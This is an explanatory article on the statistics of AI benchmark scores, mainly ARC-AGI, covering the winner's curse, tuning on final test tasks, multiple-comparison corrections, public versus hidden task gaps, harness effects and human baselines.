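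For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected excess is the standard deviation between runs times a factor c, which depends on the number of runs. The last column uses 1.94 points, the figure for the NVARC system on ARC-AGI-2:

| Runs | c | Expected excess of the best run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.9 |

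Statisticians call this bias the **winner's curse**, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. It affects ARC-AGI results when a team reports its best run, when it tunes its settings on the tasks used for the final score, and when many teams compete on the same hidden tasks. Rerunning a system on the same tasks exposes a lucky run, because the luck doesn't carry over. But a system tuned to those tasks can score high on every rerun, so only new tasks will reveal the problem.

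### Report the mean of all runs

The best NVARC configuration that Nguyen and Trinh tested more than once scored 33.61, 34.86, 33.06, 33.19 and 30.56 in five runs. The mean is 33.06, and the best run is 1.8 points higher, slightly less than the expected 2.3. They give both the mean and the best score in their abstract and label them clearly.

The label matters because Nguyen and Trinh made 189 runs on the semi-private set. Of these, 136 used NVARC with their own trained versions of its network and scored at least 10. These 136 averaged 29.57, and the highest was 34.86. If one unchanging system with that average had produced all 136, the expected best score would still be about 34.6. The highest score alone is therefore no evidence that any of the changes helped.

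The repeated runs are much better evidence. The five-run mean of 33.06 is 4.1 points above the original system's four-run mean. Selection inflates means too, but less than it inflates single scores. If nine equally good configurations had three runs each, we would expect the highest of the nine means to exceed the true average by about 1.7 points. The 4.1-point gain is well above that. The same configuration's lead of 1.33 points over earlier runs with the same training is smaller than that, and Nguyen and Trinh describe it as within the run-to-run variation.

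Their highest score overall, 56.67 with a larger model, comes from a single run. Two runs of a nearly identical configuration scored 54.44 and 55.28. The mean of the three, about 55.5, is a more cautious estimate of what another run would score.

Reporting the mean takes no extra runs if the team has already made them, but it gives a lower headline number than a competitor's best run. It also requires a rule for failed runs. Nguyen and Trinh state next to their table that their averages for groups of runs leave out 16 runs that scored below 10 or returned no score. Some of these had technical faults, and leaving them out is reasonable when measuring how well a working system does. However, a team that decides which failures to exclude after seeing the scores can raise its mean considerably.

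### Tuning on the tasks that produce the final score

Moghe and Chin tried 45 configurations of their pipeline on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, varying the number of pattern-finding agents, the randomness of the agents' output and the number of candidate programs. They then picked one configuration and used its score on the same 400 tasks in their comparisons. They disclose this and say that choosing the configuration on one part of the tasks and testing it on the rest would have been cleaner.

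We can estimate how much such a choice adds. If several configurations are equally good and any two of them disagree on a share d of N tasks, the best score will exceed the true average by about

c × √(d/2N),

where c is the factor from the table for the number of configurations. Luck that affects all configurations equally, such as an easy set of tasks, doesn't influence which one wins, so the formula leaves it out.

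For the pipeline, 45 is far too many configurations to allow for, because they come from only 18 separate runs and most were never close to the best. The pipeline never exceeded 45.5% with one pattern-finding agent or 52.75% with two, compared with 57.50% for the chosen configuration with five. So the choice was mostly among three levels of randomness. If these were equally good and disagreed on 12.75% of tasks, as the pipeline and the orchestrator did, picking the best would add about 1 point to the score, which is small compared with the pipeline's 27.5-point gain over a single reasoning call.

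The orchestrator's 9.75-point gain over the pipeline may be biased for a different reason. Choosing the configuration by the pipeline's results should favour the pipeline, if anything. But Moghe and Chin designed the orchestrator after reading records of the pipeline's failures. If those records came from the same 400 tasks, the design may suit these tasks better than new ones. No formula can estimate this bias, because nobody can list the other designs Moghe and Chin might have tried.

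Moghe and Chin give three reasons to trust their results. Nearby configurations score within a few points of the chosen one, the gains hold across most configurations, and the systems rank in the same order with a second model, Qwen3-235B. The first two reasons address the choice of settings well. The third shows that the gains don't depend on one model, but they tested the second model on 99 of the same 400 tasks, so this result can't rule out overfitting to those tasks.

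A team can avoid this problem by setting aside some tasks for the final score and choosing the configuration on the rest. With 100 tasks for choosing and 300 for the final score, the pipeline's 95% interval would widen from ±4.8 to ±5.6 points, and the sweep of 45 configurations would cost a quarter as much. A team that has already used all its tasks can still do a partial check without new model calls by picking the best configuration on a random half of the tasks, scoring it on the other half, and averaging the results over many random splits. This corrects for the choice of settings but not for design ideas that came from the tasks themselves.

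A final set also stops being final if the team uses it repeatedly during development. Nguyen and Trinh kept 30 public tasks out of most of their training but repeatedly consulted the results on them while developing the system, so they call these tasks a development subset, not an untouched test set.

### Many teams on one hidden set

Teams in a competition can tune their systems to hidden tasks without seeing them. A team submits two versions of its system, keeps the one with the higher score, changes something else and submits again. After many rounds, the system contains the changes that happened to suit those tasks.

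Chollet and colleagues identified this as a flaw of ARC-AGI-1. All four competitions up to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks for the scores shown during the contest, and teams had received on the order of 10,000 such scores. The total may have been higher, since the 2024 competition alone had 17,789 entries, although some may not have produced a score. Teams could learn a tiny amount about the hidden tasks from each score. Chollet and colleagues describe a "significant risk of overfitting" but don't estimate its size.

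They proposed one hidden set for scores during the competition and another for the final ranking, and ARC-AGI-2 has both. *ARC Prize 2025*, the technical report on that year's competition, records 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries between 26 March and 3 November, or about ten entries per team (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026)).

Two of the top teams have reported scores that are higher than their scores on the private set. Nguyen and Trinh cite 27.64% on hidden tasks for NVARC, which scored 24.03% on the private set. ARC Prize's description of the method used by MindsAI, the third-placed team, mentions 15.42%, compared with 12.64% in the final ranking. If the higher scores come from the competition's running leaderboard, we would expect lower scores on the private set because teams chose their best results. But scores on two separate sets of 120 tasks can easily differ by 3 or 4 points by chance, so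 this is weak evidence of a selection effect.

A separate final set removes the benefit of tuning to the leaderboard but not the winner's curse, because the winner is still the team with the highest score on that set. The size of the bias depends mainly on how many systems are close to the top, not on how many enter. If ten equally good systems disagree with one another on 20% of 120 tasks, the winner's score will be about 4.4 points too high. The second-best system will typically be only about 1.6 points behind, so luck alone rarely produces a clear leader. NVARC won in 2025 by 7.5 points, so it was probably the best system, even if its score was somewhat lucky. Fourth and fifth place were 0.14 points apart, which is a sixth of a task, and their order could easily have been different on other tasks.

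The 2026 competition was closer. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. If these four were equally good and disagreed on 10% of the tasks, the winning score of 91.25% would be about 2 points too high. The bias would be smaller if the winner were clearly better than the others.

Organisers can also limit submissions, but this helps less than a separate final set. Cutting a team's entries from 100 to 10 reduces the expected excess of its best score only from 2.5 to 1.5 standard deviations. Technical faults also do more harm when submissions are limited. One of Nguyen and Trinh's runs timed out and returned no score, and under a strict limit it would have used up one of their few submissions.

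### Estimating the winner's curse on a leaderboard

With task-level results for every system, an organiser can estimate the bias directly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, adapt the bootstrap for this purpose:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N tasks, returning each before the next draw. They use m = N^0.9, which is 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500.
2. Rank all systems on the drawn tasks. Take the winner's score on these tasks and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
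3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because smaller sets produce more luck, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Drawing fewer than N tasks matters when the top systems are close, because an ordinary bootstrap would treat the leader's small observed lead as real and rank the leader first in too many of the resamples.

On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and results from 173 systems, the method lowers the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. In a robustness check in the same paper, the adjustment is 1.1 to 1.2 points instead of 0.9. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points and is largest on the two with only 50 tasks. Four of the benchmarks have 114 to 140 tasks, about the size of an ARC-AGI-2 set, and their adjustments are 0.2 (on a benchmark with one clear leader), 1.1, 1.9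 and 2.2 points.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, so it removes most of the bias.

Xu and colleagues also compare the adjustment with the 13 increases in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025, seven of which were smaller than 0.9 points. They advise developers to claim a record only when their lead is larger than the estimated inflation. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the comparison is rough because the previous record was also the best of many results. It was therefore also too high, so part of the inflation cancels out. A paired test between the old and new leaders is a more direct way to check whether the new one is better.

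Outsiders can apply the method to ARC-AGI's public tasks, and ARC Prize could publish an adjustment for each hidden set without revealing anything useful about the tasks. The method doesn't correct for leaked tasks, submissions adapted to earlier scores, or results that a team chose not to publish. Collecting more tasks reduces the bias from choosing the best result, but halving that bias takes about four times as many tasks.

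### Decide what counts before seeing the scores

Selection can also happen in the analysis. A team that can choose between pass@1 and pass@2, between two task sets and among several baselines has many possible headline results, and one of them may look good by chance. The team can avoid this by writing down the metric, the tasks, the number of runs and the main comparison beforehand.

Nguyen and Trinh did this for one decision. They had removed some of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's experts, the specialised parts that divide the model's work, to fit it into limited memory. They wanted to know whether a version smaller than their reference, which had 384 experts per layer, would be good enough. Before testing two candidates, they decided to accept one only if it ran at least 5% faster and the lower end of the interval for its change in accuracy was above −1 point. The version with 288 experts passed,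 with a lower end of −0.73. The version with 320 failed, with −4.46, although it had succeeded on slightly more attempts than the smaller one on an earlier set of tasks (84 of 246, against 80). Without the rule, they could have used the earlier result to justify keeping either version.

Writing such a plan takes little time. The main drawback is that a finding outside the plan has to wait for confirmation on new tasks, and ARC-AGI has few of those. A team can still report the finding as exploratory.

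### Holm's correction for several comparisons

Some studies need several comparisons. If a team tests three differences that don't exist, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³ = 14% when the tests are independent. Holm's correction, which the statistician Sture Holm published in 1979, keeps that chance at or below 5% however many comparisons there are and however they depend on one another:

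1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on.
3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to that value. Set anything above 1 to 1.
4. Count a result as significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

Nguyen and Trinh report three p-values for comparisons involving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next:

| Comparison | Discordant results | p-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value |
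|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model against their fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | 23 to 6 | 0.0023 | 3 | 0.007 |
| Version with the 288 experts most used on ARC against the full model | 23 to 43 | 0.019 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Version with 384 experts against the full model | 31 to 22 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |

The first two results remain significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by three, which would raise the second to 0.057. Holm's method gives the same protection and never yields fewer significant results, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni here.

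The correction doesn't fix p-values that were too small to begin with. The first p-value comes from the best of three runs of the full model, and Nguyen and Trinh say they didn't adjust for that choice. The other two count every test input three times, once for each run, so Nguyen and Trinh call those tests descriptive. The example shows the arithmetic, but a firm conclusion would need one averaged result per task.

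Holm's correction lowers power. A single comparison can reach significance with six discordant tasks, all in favour of one system. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value can reach significance only if there are at least seven such tasks, and with all 3,160 pairs of 80 systems, at least 17. A team can limit this loss of power by testing only the comparisons it cares about, such as its new system against the previous best, but it has to count every comparison it ran, including those it leaves out of the paper.

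### Checking again after every run

Holm's correction assumes that the team tests once, after collecting all its data. If the team tests after every run and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, a false positive becomes more likely. With five equally spaced checks of an ordinary 5% test, the probability rises to about 14%. A leaderboard that adds runs and updates its ranking has the same problem.

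*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that remains valid however often someone checks the results. For each claim that one model beats another, the method keeps a running total, like a gambler's money. The total starts at 1, and each run is treated as a bet that the first model is better. If that model is no better, the total doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A version of Holm's correction then raises the threshold to account for comparing all pairs of models.

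Gao and colleagues ran ten open models 20 times each on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. In nine of the 20 runs, the models ranked differently than they did over all 20. All the reversals occurred among three closely matched models, so a single run was enough to order the rest. Their method established the order of 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, but the order of three models remained unresolved even after 20. In simulations with repeated checks, both uncorrected comparisons and t-tests with Holm's correction produced false claims more often than the intended 5%.

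ARC-AGI sets would need many more runs, because they have about a tenth as many tasks. In one simulation with ten models and 100 tasks, where the true averages were either equal or at least 4.5 points apart, the method took 56 runs to find 90% of the real differences. A full run of Qwen3.8-27B on 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks costs $54, so 56 runs would cost about $3,000 for that one inexpensive model. The guarantee also covers only the tasks in the set, so a certified lead may not hold on new tasks.

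## Compare scores from different task sets, harnesses and human baselines

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation, but not for differences in what the scores measure. If one system ran on public tasks and another on hidden ones, or if only one had access to its earlier reasoning, the gap between their scores reflects both ability and test conditions. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the gap but wouldn't separate the two. Comparisons with people have the same problem, because several different human averages exist for the same benchmark.

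### A nine-point drop on hidden tasks

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network, and reported a score of 41% on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported a score of 32% for the same method on the 100 semi-private tasks. A drop like this can indicate overfitting.

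The two sets have no tasks in common, so a paired test is impossible and the unpaired formula applies:

√(0.41 × 0.59/400 + 0.32 × 0.68/100) = 5.3 points.

The drop is therefore 9 points, plus or minus 10. If HRM's true success rate were the same on both sets, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. ARC Prize reasonably calls the drop "on the high side of normal variation".

ARC Prize suggests that a badly overfitted model might have scored 10% or less on the hidden tasks. The 32% score rules out a drop that large, because its Wilson interval starts at 24%. Milder overfitting is much harder to exclude, because a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true drop only if the drop is at least about 15 points. Adding public tasks would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number of them, the 100 hidden tasks would leave an uncertainty of 9 points either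 way.

A larger drop wouldn't have proved overfitting either, because the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks seem to be easier. In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared five systems on the two sets. The intervals below assume 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program search with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | −1 ± 11 |
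| icecuber, winner of the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% | 22 ± 9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 ± 8 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 ± 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 ± 5 |
| HRM (2025) | 41% | 32% | 9 ± 10 |

Only icecuber's drop is clearly too large to be due to chance. ARC Prize lists small samples, contaminated training data, overfitting and uneven difficulty as possible reasons for the general pattern. A difference in difficulty between the sets affects all of these systems, so it is better to compare HRM's drop with theirs than with zero, and by that comparison it is unremarkable.

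HRM's design also limits how it could have overfitted. It learns each task from its demonstration pairs during training and can't attempt a task it hasn't trained on, so ARC Prize had to retrain the network with the hidden tasks' demonstrations. Memorised answers to the public tasks wouldn't have helped on the hidden ones, but Sapient could still have chosen design settings that happened to suit the public set. Because the two scores come from separately trained networks, the gap between them also includes random variation from training, which the formula leaves out.

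Vahdati and colleagues found drops of 10% to 20% between public and private scores, but only 13 of the 66 papers in their survey report both. They suspect that the problem is larger than these papers show, which is plausible because a team with a big drop has a reason not to publish it. However, some of the reported drop must occur because the public tasks are easier.

### Should ARC-AGI-2 scores agree within three points?

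Under its testing policy, ARC Prize accepts a submitted system's score when the public and semi-private results are in "good agreement", which means within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

Three points is a very small gap for sets of 120 tasks. At a score of 50%, the gap between two random sets of that size has a standard error of 6.5 points, so it would exceed three points and break the rule by chance in about 64% of cases.

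The real sets are not random samples. Chollet and colleagues calculated the share of people who fully solved each task, then grouped the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one point between sets. This makes a system's scores more alike only to the extent that the tasks people find hard are also hard for the system. If r is the correlation between the human solve rate and the system's success on a task, and the relationship is roughly linear, matching reduces the standard error to 6.5 × √(1 − r²):

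| Correlation r | Standard error of the gap (points) | Chance that the gap exceeds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from matching) | 6.5 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 59% |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 29% |

The correlation would have to be about 0.97 to reduce false alarms to 5%, which is hard to believe because each human solve rate comes from ten people at most. Chollet and colleagues also used results from existing AI systems to match the sets, but those systems solved so few ARC-AGI-2 tasks that their results can't have distinguished many of the tasks.

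Matching task sets also doesn't reduce run-to-run variation. With NVARC's standard deviation of 1.94 points, scores from one run on each of two perfectly matched sets would break the rule 27% of the time.

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) says that any approach scores "remarkably similarly" on the public and semi-private sets. If that holds for systems in the middle of the scale, matching works much better than the table suggests. But tiny recursive models score below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, and at a score of 5%, results on even two random sets would typically differ by less than 3 points.

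Two results from the middle of the scale fit the calculation better. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.11% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 3.2 points. The paper suggests three causes: weaker performance on unseen tasks, a privacy mode of OpenAI's service that disables tool calls, and a period of instability that caused many requests to fail. The instability may well have contributed, as the cost per task roughly doubled. But the gap has an uncertainty of 11 points either way, so chance alone could explain it. ARC Prize put the system at the top of its leaderboard in February 2026, so it either applied the limit loosely or had a different one at the time.

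In the other case, Nguyen and Trinh got 49.86% from the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B on the public tasks, while ARC Prize measured 42.36% on the semi-private ones. Under a strict reading of the rule, this 7.5-point gap would be a warning, but it is only slightly larger than one standard error, and the two tests also used different software and settings.

If overfitting makes a system near the middle of the scale truly 10 points worse on hidden tasks, the rule flags it about 88% of the time. But the rule also flags more than half of the systems that haven't overfit, and in half of those false alarms the hidden score is higher, which overfitting to public tasks can't explain.

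A range of about two standard errors would be more reasonable. For unmatched sets, that is 13 points at a score of 50% and 5.5 points at 95%. ARC Prize could set a better range from its own data, since it has tested many models on both sets. The average gap would show whether one set is harder, and the scatter around that average would show how much the gap normally varies.

On ARC-AGI-3, the 15-point limit on the difference between public and semi-private scores is too loose for weak systems. ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher than public ones, because the public games are harder. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores as 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard. This difference is in the opposite direction but well within the limit, and even a leaderboard score of zero would have passed because the public score is below 15%.

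ARC Prize also watches the gap because the hidden tasks may have leaked if it narrows over time. This check is sensible for scores in the middle of the scale, but it is of little use for ARC-AGI-1 today, because any gap has to shrink as both scores approach 100%.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness can change a score by far more than the choice of task set. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". These are the best results from each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. The full results allow a comparison at the same setting:

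| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Sampling error can't explain gaps of this size. Even if the semi-private set had only 25 games, the 62.7% score would be uncertain by at most about 20 points either way. The adapter also scores far higher at all six settings.

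The difference is in what the model retains between requests. With the standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). The adapter runs cost less at every setting ($17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort), so the higher score didn't come from spending more.

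OpenAI had argued in July 2026 that a test should use these two features, retained reasoning and compaction, because its models train with them and its products use them. It had looked at why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the games and found that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both features, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

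ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when they all use the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. The adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its provider built for it.

The adapter score is the relevant one for a customer who will use OpenAI's own software. A fixed harness is better for ranking models, because a difference between scores obtained with two providers' adapters could come from either the models or the software. There is a good argument for using the adapter in comparisons with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The argument is weaker for harnesses that let the model write and run code. ARC Prize, which also tested Astra in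 one of these, points out that its human participants had no such tools.

Mixing harnesses makes comparisons misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so about 37 points of the 92-point gap came from changing the harness and the reasoning setting. The remaining 55 points are still a large improvement.

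After the July results, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although only OpenAI's model had the two extra settings. Chollet told the outlet that such differences create "a potential parity issue", but that he accepts them "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Clear reporting lets readers avoid a false comparison, but a fair one would still require running Opus 5 with equivalent features.

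### Which human level?

Claims that a system has passed "human level" on ARC-AGI-2 depend on which human figure they use:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Human success on the selected tasks, aggregated by task |
| 66% | Share of all attempted test inputs that people solved, after task selection |
| 62% | The same share for all candidate tasks, including rejected ones (8,277 of 13,405 attempts) |
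| 60% | "Human panel (average)" in the launch announcement |
| 53% | About 4.8 solvers per semi-private task, divided by nine participants |

The 75%, 66% and 62% are from Chollet and colleagues, who tested 407 people. ARC Prize's notes to the task files also give 66% as the average on the public evaluation tasks. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize lists the 60% next to semi-private AI scores but doesn't explain the calculation.

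The 53% is estimated from a chart of how many people solved each task, and it depends heavily on how many people tried each one. Chollet and colleagues put the average at about 9 to 10 participants, which makes the estimate 48% to 53%. But their technical report counts 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, or only 7.3 per input. Dividing 4.8 solvers by 7.3 attempts gives 66%, the same as one of the official averages. The figure of 9 to 10 may include people who skipped the task, because the report counts an attempt only if someone viewed the task for more than five seconds. So the 53% and the 66% may describe much the same performance.

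TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports a verified score of 54% for Poetiq's system on the semi-private tasks, which is above one of these averages and below the others. The score's 95% interval runs from 45% to 63%, so even the comparison with 60% was inconclusive. Today's best models, at about 95%, are well above every average but below the 100%.

No single person is known to have scored that 100%, which resembles a pooled score. If ten people each had an independent 50% chance of solving each task, about 99% of the tasks would have at least two solvers. The 100% shows that the tasks are solvable, which is what ARC Prize wanted to establish, but a comparable AI score would pool the results of about ten systems or runs.

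The requirement is also slightly weaker than it sounds, because a person had to solve only one of a task's test inputs. In the same row of its table, the launch announcement lists 98% for ARC-AGI-1, but that number matches the score of one of two people who tried the private tasks. A reader comparing the figures in that row could conclude that ARC-AGI-2 is easier for people, although Chollet and colleagues designed it to take more thought.

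### Put an interval on the human figure too

A human average comes from a sample of people and a sample of tasks, so it has the same uncertainties as an AI score. If human success rates vary as much between ARC-AGI-2 tasks as they did in H-ARC (a standard deviation of 23.2 points), an average over 120 tasks is uncertain by about ±4 points as an estimate for new tasks of the same kind. The choice of volunteers adds further uncertainty.

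Selecting tasks by their human results makes the average human score on them too high. If only 10% of people can solve a task and ten people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two will solve it, which is enough for the task to be included. The included tasks of this kind will show an average solve rate of 23%, more than twice the true rate, so a new group of volunteers would do worse on them.

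The test conditions may have pushed the average in the other direction. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn more by abandoning hard tasks quickly. Giving up after ten seconds counted as a failed attempt. A confidence interval doesn't account for these effects, because it describes how similar volunteers would do under the same rules.

ARC Prize has released the human results for the public tasks, so a team can compare its system's scores with the human solve rates using a paired bootstrap that resamples tasks. It should also resample the volunteers, because a different group might have had different solve rates.

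The human solve rate in the public ARC-AGI-3 data depends on the averaging method. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with the whole game solved. Averaging the 25 games' solve rates instead gives 45%, mainly because one difficult game accounts for 54 of the attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the 45% figure, with games as the unit, is about 37% to 53%.

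These are completion rates, so they can't be compared with an official ARC-AGI-3 score, which also depends on the number of actions. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games on the official scale. A score of 100% is therefore far above the average person. It means completing every level about as efficiently as the median player who completed it.

For some levels, that median comes from very few people. Only two of 14 players finished the public game bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the median of two action counts. Suppose those counts were 40 and 60, which makes the baseline 50. A system that takes 50 actions scores 1 on the level. If both players had taken 40, the same 50 actions would score 0.64, because the formula squares the ratio 40/50.
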